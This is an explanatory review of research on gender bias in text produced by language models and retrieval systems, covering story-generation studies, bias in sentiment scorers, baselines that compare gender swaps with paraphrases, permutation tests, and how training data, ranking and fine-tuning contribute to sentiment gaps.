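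Counting trait words reveals little about where a story takes place or what happens in it. Lucy and Bamman (2021) examined these aspects in an early study, *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*. They took sentences about 2,154 characters from 402 contemporary novels and had GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, continue each sentence five times.

The prompts contained no gendered pronouns, so GPT-3 sometimes made the same character a woman in one story and a man in another. One prompt was "Douloti understood some and didn't understand some." GPT-3 continued it once with Douloti as a man who "didn't care to understand" and once with Douloti as a woman who noticed another character's sympathy. Lucy and Bamman collected 7,334 paired stories of this kind, so they could compare women and men who started from the same sentence.

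Software sorted the stories' vocabulary into 50 topics, so the average topic takes up 2% of a story. In the matched stories, when the main character was a woman, family took up 0.7 percentage points more of the story and appearance 0.6 points more, while war took up 0.6 points less and politics 0.3 points less. A sentiment score might reflect the difference in war, but it can miss the differences in politics and family, because a story about an election can be as cheerful as one about a new baby.

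The researchers also compared the adjectives and verbs attached to the characters with lists of words for appearance, intellect and power. Descriptions of women focused more on appearance and less on power, even in the matched stories, where intellect showed no clear difference. Even when the prompt gave them a powerful action, characters who weren't men were described as less powerful, on average, than men in general.

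The matched stories can't show whether the character's gender or the topic came first. GPT-3 may have written about war because the character was a man, or it may have introduced soldiers and then chosen "he" to fit them. Either order would link men with war in the stories, but only the first would be a response to gender.

More recent work specifies the child's gender in advance. Biased Tales, a 2025 dataset by Donya Rooein and colleagues, documents how the heroes and other elements of children's stories vary with gender and culture. According to *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), Biased Tales suggests that stories about non-Western children emphasise traditional themes more often than modern ones.

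Ouyang and colleagues extended this approach to 349,920 stories in eight languages, written by three small open models. Another language model listed the adjectives for each hero and the words for the setting. People checked 800 stories and found at least some support in the text for about 86% of the listed details.

In every language, the two larger models used more communal adjectives in stories about girls than in stories about boys. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B also used more words for intellect when describing boys, especially in Arabic and Russian, while Llama 3.1 8B used more words for agency when describing them, especially in Japanese and Spanish. A model that seems balanced on one trait in English could therefore be slanted on another trait or in another language.

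The settings differed as well. In Qwen's stories, "forest" and "river" were more common for boys, and "kitchen" and "garden" for girls. All four words are neutral or pleasant, so a sentiment score would not reflect this difference.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed almost no gender differences. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary and generic plots rather than greater fairness, since a tool can treat girls and boys alike by writing much the same story for everyone.

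### Compliments that form a pattern

A higher sentiment score for women can be part of a stereotype. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B for short biographies and profiles of people in 63 occupations, without specifying a gender. They then sorted the results by pronoun and looked for words that were significantly more common for one gender.

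On average, the models generated more women than men, and the share of women usually exceeded their real share of the occupation in the United States. But the descriptions still differed by gender. Among GPT-4o mini's engineers, words such as "empowered" and "young" were more typical of women, while "startup" and "technical" were more typical of men. A study that only counted women and men would miss these differences and might conclude that the models had overcome an old bias, or even overcorrected it.

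Across many occupations, women's descriptions were more likely to contain words related to empathy, passion, inspiration, awards, diversity and yoga, while men's were more likely to mention sports. The words that distinguished women's descriptions from men's also resembled those the models used when the prompt did specify a gender. This resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o mini than in the older GPT-3.5.

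Many of the words for women are compliments, and a typical sentiment tool would score "inspire" and "award" as positive. But Mickel and colleagues think the pattern is harmful, because constant praise for inspiring women suggests that individual effort is enough to overcome discrimination, and associating women with advocacy makes fixing unfair institutions seem like women's work.

That interpretation is debatable. Some readers will see a biography of an award-winning engineer as simple admiration, and the word counts can't show which reading is more common. But the difference exists either way, and is a reason not to treat a sentiment gap in women's favour, like the small ones that most of the recent tests of generators found, as proof that women are better off.

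### Fixing the trait and watching the gender

Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual test in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*. They named traits in the prompt and examined the characters' gender, rather than naming a woman or a man and examining the traits. They collected 148,082 simple children's stories from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Some prompts asked only for a story, while others added one, two or six attributes from a list of 25 personality traits, such as caring, aggressive or manipulative, and three types of ending.

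The researchers counted gendered words in the stories, using a list of 14,255 names, pronouns and other terms. In stories with no specified trait, between 69% and 73% of the gendered words were male for four of the five models. The smallest DeepSeek model was close to even, but it also wrote the worst stories.

For GPT-4o, adding a trait that psychologists consider stereotypically feminine moved the share about 10 percentage points towards female words, while adding a stereotypically masculine trait moved it about 5 points towards male words. Across the models, about 60% of the shifts were in the direction that the psychological research predicts, compared with 50% by chance. The stereotypes therefore influence the gender of the characters these models write, but are far from determining it.

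Masoudian and colleagues also sorted the traits by sentiment, which helps separate the effect of tone from that of the stereotype. With negative traits, the models followed the stereotypes: masculine traits moved the stories towards male words, and feminine traits moved them towards female words. With positive traits, even the masculine ones moved the stories towards female words in every model but the smallest. The researchers link this to the "women are wonderful" effect. Tone and stereotype can therefore have opposite effects, and a single score for either would miss part of the pattern.

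The method counts gendered words over the whole story without identifying who has the trait, which is a serious limitation. A story about aggression could be full of male words because the bully is a boy or because the victim is. The method also can't show that models prefer male characters in general. In *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner (2024) asked ChatGPT for stories about people in equal numbers of stereotypically male and female professions. Of the 2,102 stories, 66% had female characters. The biographies in the study by Mickel and colleagues also leaned towards women. Naming a job may bring out a preference for women that a request for a simple children's story doesn't, although the studies also used different models and counted gender differently.

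### Stories that change with the user's name

A user's name can influence a story even if the request says nothing about gender. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a study in which Eloundou and colleagues regenerated ChatGPT's replies under different user names. Overall quality didn't vary with the gender or ethnicity a name suggested, but users with female-sounding names more often received stories with female main characters.

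OpenAI lists matching a hero's gender to the user's as a difference that some people might welcome and others might not. A girl may enjoy a story about a girl, but a name is weak evidence of what the user wants to read, and the user may be writing for someone else. The bedtime stories also appear, to some extent, to match the hero's abilities or ambitions to that gender, which goes further than matching the gender alone.

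GPT-4o compared two replies to the same request, with the names hidden, and judged whether the differences were harmful. Its judgments on gender matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time. OpenAI has since made the method part of its standard tests for new models.

The study's low rate of harmful stereotypes, under 0.1% overall, is compatible with the slant in the bedtime stories because the two studies could detect different things. A judge who compares two stories will notice if a girl dreams of marriage while a boy becomes a scientist, but has no reason to object to a single heroine in a kitchen or a shortfall of half an agency word. Those differences become visible only when researchers add up thousands of stories.

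## How far can the measurements be trusted?

Most of the sentiment gaps measured in text generators are at most about 4% of the scoring scale, so a small flaw in the method could create, hide or reverse a gap. The scoring software is the first place to look for such a flaw.

### Bias in the scorer

A sentiment scorer might rate a sentence about a woman differently from the same sentence about a man. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) tested this on 219 entries to a competition for software that rates the emotion in tweets. The study filled 11 templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]", with pairs of terms like "my mom" and "my dad", or with first names. An unbiased scorer would give both versions of a sentence the same score. The templates produced 8,640 sentences and 1,584 comparisons between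 women and men for each entry.

Thirty-six entries rated how positive the writer's state of mind was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of these, 22 consistently gave higher scores to the sentences about women, nine gave higher scores to those about men, and five showed no significant difference. The average shift was at most 0.03, or 3% of the scale, though the largest for any pair of sentences, across all the emotions in the competition, was 0.34. (The averages cover only pairs that differ in the same direction, so an entry's net bias was smaller.)

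A bias of 2% or 3% is about as large as many of the gaps in generated text, and for most of these entries it is in the same direction. Such a scorer would make a tool that wrote identically about women and men seem to write more positively about women. The shifts also tended to be larger in sentences with no emotion word, such as "I saw my sister in the market", which is a concern for poetry because most of its lines are neutral.

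Names also suggest race. Twenty-nine of the 36 entries gave higher scores to sentences with European American names, such as Amanda, than to those with African American names, such as Ebony. A study that uses names to indicate gender therefore needs the same racial mix of names for each gender. Most of the entries without a significant gender difference did badly on real tweets, so choosing an accurate scorer would not have been enough to avoid gender bias. All of these systems date from 2018, and newer ones may behave differently, but the test sentences are freely available and anyone can run them through a current scorer.

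One remedy is to mask gender before scoring, for example by replacing "the woman" with "the person" and "she" with "they". Masking is rarely complete, since words like "actress" and "beard" still reveal gender, and a trained classifier could respond to them.

Another remedy is to swap the gendered words in the finished text and score it again. Suppose the true gap in women's favour is *g*, and the scorer adds a bonus *b* to any text with female words. The original texts show a gap of *g* + *b*. After the swap, the bonus goes to the texts that were originally about men, so the gap becomes *g* − *b*. The average of the two gaps is *g*, and half the difference between them is *b*. In Xu and Wang's stories, the swap reduced the average gap from 1.8 to 1.6 percentage points. If the bonus is the same for every text, the true gap is 1.7 points and the bonus is only 0.1.

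A third option is to use several scorers. Huang and colleagues compared theirs with human ratings of 100 generated sentences and found correlations of 0.79 for BERT, 0.75 for Google's sentiment service and 0.67 for the counter of opinion words. The counter is the least accurate, but its agreement with a trained classifier is better evidence than agreement between two classifiers that may have learned the same prejudices from similar text.

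Sentiment scorers can give different results even for the direction of a gap. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 continue BOLD's sentence openings about actors, then divided the average score for women by the average for men. The ratio was 1.03 with VADER, slightly in women's favour, and 0.94 with a trained classifier, slightly in men's. The second figure may be unreliable, because the paper links to a model built for answering questions, not rating sentiment. The researchers also scored each opening together with its continuation, so the rated text included the gendered words.

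### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Language models respond to almost any change in a prompt. If replacing "he" with "she" leads to a different story, the cause could be the change of gender or just the change of a word. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Compared to What?* by comparing gender swaps with paraphrases that should make no difference.

The test used 919 medical exam questions, each with a patient description and four possible answers. Questions in which the patient's gender mattered to the diagnosis had been removed. Each question also had one version with the gendered words swapped and another with one sentence reworded. Two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 answered all the versions. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

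| Model | After a gender swap | After a paraphrase | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

In the smaller model, swapping the patient's gender changed about one diagnosis in seven, but rewording a sentence changed almost as many, so testing only the gender swap could overstate the effect of gender. By the same comparison, the larger model did respond to gender itself, but the swap changed diagnoses only 1.4 percentage points more often than rewording did.

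The comparison is fair only if the gender swap and the paraphrase are edits of about the same size. In a separate experiment, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers to one medical question, while those that altered 60% changed 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore had another model write paraphrases that changed about as many tokens as the gender swap did. For a one-word swap, the paraphrase might replace only "somewhat" with "fairly".

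Their main statistical test compares the two edits prompt by prompt:

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

Here $p_i$ is an original prompt, $p_i'$ is the version with the gender swapped, and $p_i''$ is the paraphrase. The function *d* measures how far apart the model's responses to two prompts are. For the exam questions, it compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. If Δ is positive, the gender swap had the larger effect on that prompt. A paired t-test then checks whether the average of all the Δs is further above zero than chance would explain:

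$$t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s / \sqrt{N}}$$

The bar means the average, *s* is the standard deviation of the Δs, and *N* is the number of prompts. The average Δ was 0.005 for the smaller model, which chance could easily explain, and 0.009 for the larger one, which is statistically significant.

Yang and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of medical advice, which had reported that models were sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. They ran 120 tests, covering two models, three questions, four kinds of edit and five measures of change. Only five tests, none of them involving gender, showed a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. All five involved the smaller model and an edit that added expressive language, such as "really" and exclamation marks.

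A test this strict might miss real effects, so the researchers also tried it where gender obviously matters. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's gender changed the smaller model's answer 84 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. They found a subtler effect when models had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the model's preference for "professor" by about 0.5 on a scale where preferences typically varied by 15 to 20. The effect was consistent over 4,472 biographies but rarely changed the answer.

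The negative results don't prove that gender has no effect. The study of medical advice had only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase may slightly alter a text's meaning, which would make the baseline too high. The tests also didn't involve creative writing or sentiment scores.

The problem is most serious for measures that ignore the direction of a difference, such as the sentiment neutrality score in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*. A signed gap over many prompts is safer, because incidental effects of wording should raise some scores and lower others. But if every prompt uses "the woman" and "the man", the study has tested only one pair of words, however many templates it has. It helps to use several terms for each gender and to compare two female names with each other, since a gap between Molly and Jake is little evidence of gender bias if the gap between Molly and Emily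 is as large.

For a writing tool, *d* could be the Wasserstein-1 distance between the sentiment scores of two sets of outputs. A study would then subtract the distance for a paraphrase from the distance for a gender swap. If every prompt had the same number of outputs, this would also remove much of the inflation that chance causes in both distances.

### Why the distance is never quite zero

Even two sets of outputs from the very same prompt will almost always be some distance apart, because chance differences at separate thresholds add up instead of cancelling out. The size of this effect depends on the number of outputs. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each set contains *n* of them, the average distance between two sets from the same prompt is approximately:

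$$\mathbb{E}[W_1] \approx \frac{0.44}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Chance alone can produce a distance of about 0.09 with 25 outputs per term, 0.044 with 100 and 0.004 with 10,000. A study with 25 outputs per term could therefore report a distance of 0.09 for a tool that treats women and men the same.

A permutation test estimates how much of a distance is due to chance. It pools the scores for both terms, randomly splits them into two new sets of the original sizes, and calculates the distance again. Repeating this many times shows which distances are typical when the scores don't depend on the term.

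Suppose a tool's three outputs for "The woman" score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and its three for "The man" score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The distance is 0.37, which seems large. There are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two labelled sets of three:

| Distance | Number of divisions |
|---|---|
| 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.23 | 8 |
| 0.17 | 8 |

Random labels produce an average distance of 0.23, well over half of the original 0.37. Two of the 20 divisions reach 0.37, so the probability of a distance at least this large by chance is 10%. With only three outputs per term, this probability can never be lower than 10%, even when every score for one term is below every score for the other, as is the case here.

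Thousands of scores can be divided in too many ways to list, so researchers use a random selection of the divisions. A study with several templates should shuffle the labels only within each template, because differences between templates would otherwise add variation unrelated to gender.

A permutation test accounts for randomness in a model's output but not for the model's sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues used one in their study of medical advice, with ten responses to each prompt. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the responses more than rerunning the original prompt did. Only two of those 14 changes were also larger than the effect of a paraphrase. For the larger model, gender swaps passed the permutation test on two of the three questions, but neither effect was larger than that of a paraphrase.

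### Prompts and settings

The choice of prompts can reverse a result too. Akyürek and colleagues tested GPT-3 on BOLD and on short templates by Debora Nozza and colleagues, such as "The woman is the most". They sampled five continuations of each prompt. The table shows the average score for women divided by the average for men when GPT-3 wrote ten tokens.

| Measure and tool | BOLD | Short templates |
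|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, VADER | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| Sentiment, trained classifier | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Regard | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity, Detoxify | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| Toxicity, Perspective API | 0.85 | 1.30 |

A ratio above 1 favours women for sentiment and regard, but men for toxicity, which measures offensive language. VADER's average was 25% higher for women on BOLD, but slightly lower for them on the short templates. The two toxicity tools gave opposite results for the same BOLD texts. Part of the difference between the prompt sets arises because the templates form counterfactual pairs, unlike BOLD's openings.

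Ratios also make small gaps look large when both averages are close to zero. In the original BOLD study, for example, the averages of 0.13 for women and 0.10 for men have a ratio of 1.3 but differ by only 1.5% of the scale. A difference in points is easier to interpret.

The generator's settings affected sentiment less than the choice of prompts did. Temperature controls how random the output is. When Akyürek and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.6 or lengthened the continuations from 10 to 30 tokens, VADER's sentiment ratio for GPT-3 on BOLD stayed between 1.19 and 1.27. GPT-2's ratio also changed little with text length.

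Toxicity was much less stable. For GPT-2 on BOLD, the ratio of toxicity in texts about women to toxicity in texts about men rose from 1.07 with ten tokens to 1.43 with 50. At ten tokens, lowering the temperature to 0.6 made the texts about men more toxic. The ratio also depended on which outputs were selected. With 20 continuations per prompt, it was 1.14 for the single most toxic one and 1.03 for the five most toxic. Selection matters in the same way for a poetry tool that writes many lines but shows the user only a few.

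### Short tests and realistic tasks

Even a careful result may apply only to the task that produced it. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard test of gender bias with three tasks that people might give a chatbot.

The standard test gives a model an unfinished phrase such as "accountant is" and compares the probability of a male next word, like "he" or "boy", with that of a female one. The researchers did this for 40 occupations. In the realistic tasks, the models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation, a profile of an imaginary user with that job, or a short exercise for someone learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts for every task and occupation, and the researchers sorted them by the gender of the pronouns.

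They summarised every test in three ways. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between women and men. Skew is the overall lean towards men. Stereotype is how much more often the gender matches the majority in an occupation than differs from it. For example, a model that makes 70% of engineers men and 70% of nurses women would score 0.4 for neutrality and stereotype but 0 for skew.

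Lum and colleagues then ranked seven models on each test. The table shows how well the ranking on the standard test matched the ranking on each realistic task. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
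| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

None of these correlations is significant, and their average is 0.12. Of the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three measures in the standard test. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only three of nine cases, the number expected by chance.

With only seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The mix of positive and negative correlations is more informative than the lack of significance. On the Llama models, the results also held across ten wordings of the standard test and ten of each realistic task.

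Results on one realistic task barely predicted results on another either. Across all nine models in the study, the average correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and user profiles, 0.06 between bedtime stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between profiles and exercises. Replacing the short test with a single realistic one therefore wouldn't show how a model behaves on other tasks, and a company that wants to know whether its story generator is biased has to test it on stories.

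This study concerns the gender of characters, not the tone of the text, so it is only indirectly relevant to sentiment gaps. But Bouchard found a much larger sentiment distance for GPT-4o mini on prompts about stereotypes than on open-ended ones, which suggests that tone varies with the task too. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts are less varied than real requests, and they recommend using records of actual conversations.

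### Tweets, film reviews and verse

Sentiment tools are usually trained on text in which people give opinions. The scorer in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* was trained on tweets, and the BERT scorer that Huang and colleagues used was trained on film reviews. The word "terrifying" may be praise in a review of a horror film but describe a misfortune in a bedtime story. Fiction also describes terrible events without endorsing them. In one example from Akyürek and colleagues, a toxicity tool gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to a sentence in which a man rapes a bride, although the sentence isn't derogatory about her.

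Training on the right kind of text helps only so far, since the poetry study's classifier learned from verse and still disagreed with its human raters. Whether such errors matter for gender depends on where they fall. If a scorer labels texts as positive or negative and is right 85% of the time for both labels and both genders, its mistakes shrink the gap without reversing it:

$$\text{measured gap} = (2 \times 0.85 - 1) \times \text{true gap} = 0.7 \times \text{true gap}$$

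A true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 7. Random misreading therefore makes a tool look fairer than it is.

Scoring errors that depend on a story's subject matter are worse, because they can create a gap between the scores for men and women. In the GPT-3 stories that Lucy and Bamman studied, stories about men contained more about war and stories about women more about family. A scorer that treats "enemy" and "fight" as negative and "home" and "love" as positive would rate the stories about women higher, even if readers found both equally cheerful. Masking the gender wouldn't prevent this, and several scorers could easily make the same mistake.

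The best check is to have people rate a sample of the tool's own output. Huang and colleagues' correlations are useful, but a single figure for all the sentences doesn't show whether the errors are the same for both genders. Checking this requires enough rated texts about women and about men to compare the scorer's average error for each. The raters should see the texts with the gender masked, because they may share the software's biases. For longer stories, they also need the whole text, since a story with a frightening scene may end happily.

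### What a sound study would report

Akyürek and colleagues propose a table with a row for each combination of prompts and settings and a column for each measure and scoring tool, plus one for human ratings. Readers could then see whether a gap depends on a single choice. The number of combinations grows quickly, so the researchers suggest choosing settings plausible for the application. For a poetry tool, that would mean the temperature, length and number of suggestions that its users get.

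Each sentiment entry should give the average score for women and for men, the difference between them, its margin of error and the number of outputs. If it includes a Wasserstein-1 distance, it should also give the average distance under random labels. The study should also report the change after a paraphrase of equal length and the result after swapping the gendered words in the finished text. Some of the prompts should come from real users, and publishing the outputs would let others rescore them with a better tool.

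Researchers should choose their main measure before they see any results. Akyürek and colleagues' full table for GPT-3 contains 16 sentiment ratios, from two prompt sets, two scorers and four combinations of settings. Ten favour women and six favour men, so a researcher who chose one after seeing the results could report a bias in either direction.

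## Where does the difference come from?

A sentiment gap could come from the texts a system learns from, the software that ranks stored lines, or the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. To show that one of these causes the gap, a researcher would have to change it while keeping the others fixed, then score the output again. Few studies do this for sentiment, so much of the evidence is suggestive.

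### Adjectives in books

*Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (Hoyle et al., 2019) studied how 3.5 million digitised books describe women and men. The books contain about 11 billion words, and software had already matched adjectives to the nouns they describe, giving about 37 million pairs. Male nouns and pronouns appeared about twice as often as female ones.

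The researchers ranked adjectives by how strongly they lean towards one gender, with separate lists for positive, negative and neutral words. The positive list begins with "pretty", "fair", "beautiful", "lovely" and "charming" for women, and with "faithful", "responsible", "adventurous", "grand" and "worthy" for men. Among the 200 adjectives that leaned most towards each gender, those for women more often described the body and emotions.

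The overall tone hardly differed. Among verbs with a man as their object, 37% were positive and 34% negative, compared with 36% and 35% for verbs with a woman as their object. The only significant difference in tone was that adjectives for men were more often neutral.

A model that imitated these books would therefore praise women for their looks and men for their conduct, and a word list would count both as positive. The books could then explain the stereotype without explaining the sentiment gap. But the percentages describe lists of distinctive words, not whole sentences. If "beautiful" appears far more often than "faithful", the sentences about women could still be more positive on average. Hoyle and colleagues also pooled all genres and periods, so the results might be quite different for a collection of old poems.

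### Song lyrics and fairy tales

Song lyrics are closer to verse. Betti, Abrate and Kaltenbrunner (2023), in *Large scale analysis of gender bias and sexism in song lyrics*, ran a classifier over 377,808 English songs from 1960 to 2009, flagging any song with at least one group of four lines classified as sexist. It flagged 23.7% of all songs, 30.0% of those by male solo artists and 19.6% of those by female solo artists. In a test on 190 songs labelled by people, about a quarter of the flagged songs were false alarms. That share is probably higher in the full collection, where sexist songs are likely to be rarer than the 40% in the test.

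Betti and colleagues also measured which words keep similar company in the lyrics. Software gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. The association of a word *w* with men is then:

$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

*A* is a list of male words, *B* is a list of female words, and "cos" is the similarity of two vectors, from −1 to 1. If "strong" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the male words and 0.22 to the female ones, its score is +0.08. Words for strength were closer to male words in both men's and women's songs, but more so in men's. Words for appearance had no significant link to either gender.

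Chen, Satish and colleagues (2024), in *Beats of Bias*, used the same measure on 537,553 English songs, some as recent as 2022. Appearance words leaned female in four of five genres, and intelligence words leaned male in all five. Unpleasant words, such as "terrible", "hatred" and "kill", also leaned male in every genre. This last result is the most relevant to sentiment because a model that learned it might write more negatively about men. But if pleasant words are just as close to men, the two associations would cancel out.

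In *A Moral- and Event-Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2022) scored the tone of sentences about 4,405 male and 2,125 female characters in 624 fairy tales. They used a dictionary of moral words that records the typical tone of the passages where each word appears, from −1 to +1.

Words about care and harm averaged −0.085 for female characters and −0.090 for male ones, while words about fairness and cheating averaged −0.013 and −0.029. The other three moral themes showed no clear difference. The tales are therefore slightly more positive about women, like the text most generators produce, but even the larger gap is under 1% of the scale.

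The difference may come from the plots, in which female characters weep, comb their hair and bake, while male characters hunt, judge and destroy things. In the events leading up to a marriage, women tend to weep and men tend to kill.

### Who wrote the texts?

Men, alone or in all-male groups, performed 73% of the songs that Betti and colleagues studied. This could matter because female names were significantly closer to family words than to career words in songs by male solo artists, but not in songs by female solo artists. However, the database identifies each song's performer, who may not have written it.

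There is less evidence for poetry. In the poems that trained the 2020 poetry tool, 25% of the lines after a mention of a group were negative, compared with 13% elsewhere, but these figures don't separate women from men. Choi and Kang (2025) examined 8,912 American poems from a collection used to train software that identifies themes, in *An analysis of poet demographic and thematic diversity in a poetry collection*. They counted the poets by race and ethnicity but left gender for later work.

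Choi and Kang describe another way in which available verse may be unrepresentative. Poems published before 1929 can be put online without permission, while newer ones need it, and Choi and Kang's collection contains few poems from the mid-1920s to the early 2000s. A developer who relies on texts that need no permission will train a tool mostly on old poems, with whatever attitudes to women those poems express.

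### Do models reproduce what they read?

Counting words in books and songs can't show what a model does with those texts. The BOLD study gives more direct evidence by comparing models' sentences about actors with the original Wikipedia text. In both, the texts about men had more fear and anger than those about women. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) also uses Wikipedia as a baseline, and found that 4.4% of Wikipedia text about men was negative, compared with 2.9% of text about women. Most of the models in that study wrote more positively than Wikipedia about both genders, often with a larger increase for women.

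The training collection seemed to affect sentiment. GPT-FW's text about men was slightly more negative than Wikipedia's, while models trained on HC4, the researchers' own collection, showed no such shift for either gender. This is evidence that the collection caused the difference only if the models were otherwise alike.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) traced the association between gender and occupation from a language model's training text to its output. The study used OLMo 7B, whose training text is public, and counted how often 220 occupations appeared in the same sentence as female or male words. Only 28 occupations leaned female. The average distance from an even split was 0.25, or a ratio of 75 to 25, in the training text and 0.35, or 85 to 15, in the output. Occupations that leaned male in the training text tended to lean male in the output too.

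The match between the training text and the output is good evidence that the model learned the pattern from that text, but it is only a correlation. Part of the increase may also come from the counting method. Thaler and colleagues discarded any output that mentioned both genders, which can make a modest imbalance look larger. The study also measured how often women appear, not how cheerful the text about them is. A direct test would be to train two models on the same text, with the genders swapped in one copy, and compare the tone of their output.

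### What ranking adds

The effect of a ranking program is easier to isolate, because two programs can search the same texts. In *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) compared an older program, BM25, with newer neural networks. They used 8.8 million passages and 1,765 search queries that don't refer to a gender, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect". BM25 ranks passages by the query words they contain, while the neural networks can also match words with related meanings.

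One version of their measure is the share of top passages that contain a male word minus the share that contain a female word:

$$\text{RaB}_t(q) = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \left[ m(d_i) - f(d_i) \right]$$

Here *q* is the query, *t* is the number of passages counted, and $d_i$ is the passage in position *i*. The value of *m* is 1 if the passage contains a male word such as "he" and 0 if not, and *f* is defined the same way for female words. If three of the top five passages contain a male word and two contain a female word, the score is 0.2.

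Averaged over all the queries, the top five passages leaned male by 3.0 percentage points with BM25 and by 5.9 points with a ranker based on BERT. The BERT ranker only reordered the 200 passages that BM25 had ranked highest, so the reordering must have caused the increase. The lean towards men was larger with neural rankers than with BM25 in 92 of 96 comparisons across all the neural rankers, measures and list lengths.

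Some of the increase may have been justified, since the neural rankers were also better at finding relevant passages. The figures probably also overstate the lean in ordinary searches, because Rekabsaz and Schedl picked queries where at least one program's results leaned strongly towards women or men.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) traced how a gendered word affects ranking in five rankers that, like the poetry tool, compare vectors using a dot product. They gave each ranker passages that differed only in a gendered word, then copied internal values from one version into the other to see which ones changed the score. The difference was already present in the vectors for the individual words. A few components near the end of the network then carried it into the final score, and replacing their output with an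 average value reduced the difference in scores.

These interventions are causal evidence that gender affects the score. The same components also help match words in a query to words in a passage, so the ranker's response to gender isn't separate from how it normally scores passages.

Neither study measured tone, but for a tool with this design the calculation would be simple. The difference between a stored line's scores for "The woman" and "The man" is:

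$$S(\text{woman}, y) - S(\text{man}, y) = (\mathbf{h}_{\text{woman}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{man}})^\mathsf{T} \, \mathbf{h}_y$$

As before, **h** is a vector and *y* is a stored line. A researcher could calculate this value for every line in the stock and check whether it tends to be higher for cheerful lines than for sad ones. If it does, the ranker places cheerful lines higher for women, whatever the mix of lines in the stock. Ranking is a proven source of gender bias in search results, but until someone runs this check, it is only a plausible source of a sentiment gap in poetry tools.

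### What tuning adds

After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through post-training. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then usually train it to favour the better of two answers, as judged by people or by another model. If the judges like cheerful answers, or dislike unkind ones about women in particular, this training could create a sentiment gap.

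Post-training can't be the only source, because the models in the BOLD study came before this kind of tuning and already wrote slightly more positively about women. But post-training can make text more positive overall. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used BOLD's openings about professions to compare its models before and after chat training. In the 13-billion-parameter version, average sentiment rose from 0.31 to 0.48 for writing jobs and from 0.34 to 0.58 for mental health jobs.

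The best evidence on gender comes from *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026). The study compared four stages of OLMo 3 7B: the base model, the model after fine-tuning, the model after training on preferred answers, and the final version, which was also trained on tasks with checkable answers. At each stage, the model wrote short narratives about a worker whose job, education and gender were in the prompt. This part of the study covered 15 jobs and 9,600 narratives.

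A classifier labelled every sentence as positive or negative. The table gives the results in standard deviations, and the last column is the base model's gap plus the later changes.

| Stage | Change for men since base | Change for women since base | Gap in women's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning | −1.35 | −0.89 | 0.51 |
| Preferred answers | −1.47 | −1.11 | 0.40 |
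| Checkable tasks | −1.63 | −1.23 | 0.44 |

The base model had no clear gap. Tuning made the narratives less positive for both genders, the opposite of what happened with Llama 2, but the drop was smaller for women. The resulting gap is about as large as the effect of giving the worker a university degree, which raised sentiment by 0.48. (These standard deviations describe averages of ten narratives, which vary less than single texts do, so the gap would look smaller from one narrative to the next.)

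Almost all of the gap appeared with fine-tuning, and training on preferred answers didn't widen it. This is evidence against preferences as the cause, at least for this model. However, the base model can't follow instructions, so its prompt was worded differently, which weakens the fine-tuning result. The different wording might explain some of the overall drop in tone. It is less likely to explain why the drop was smaller for women, but the study can't rule that out.

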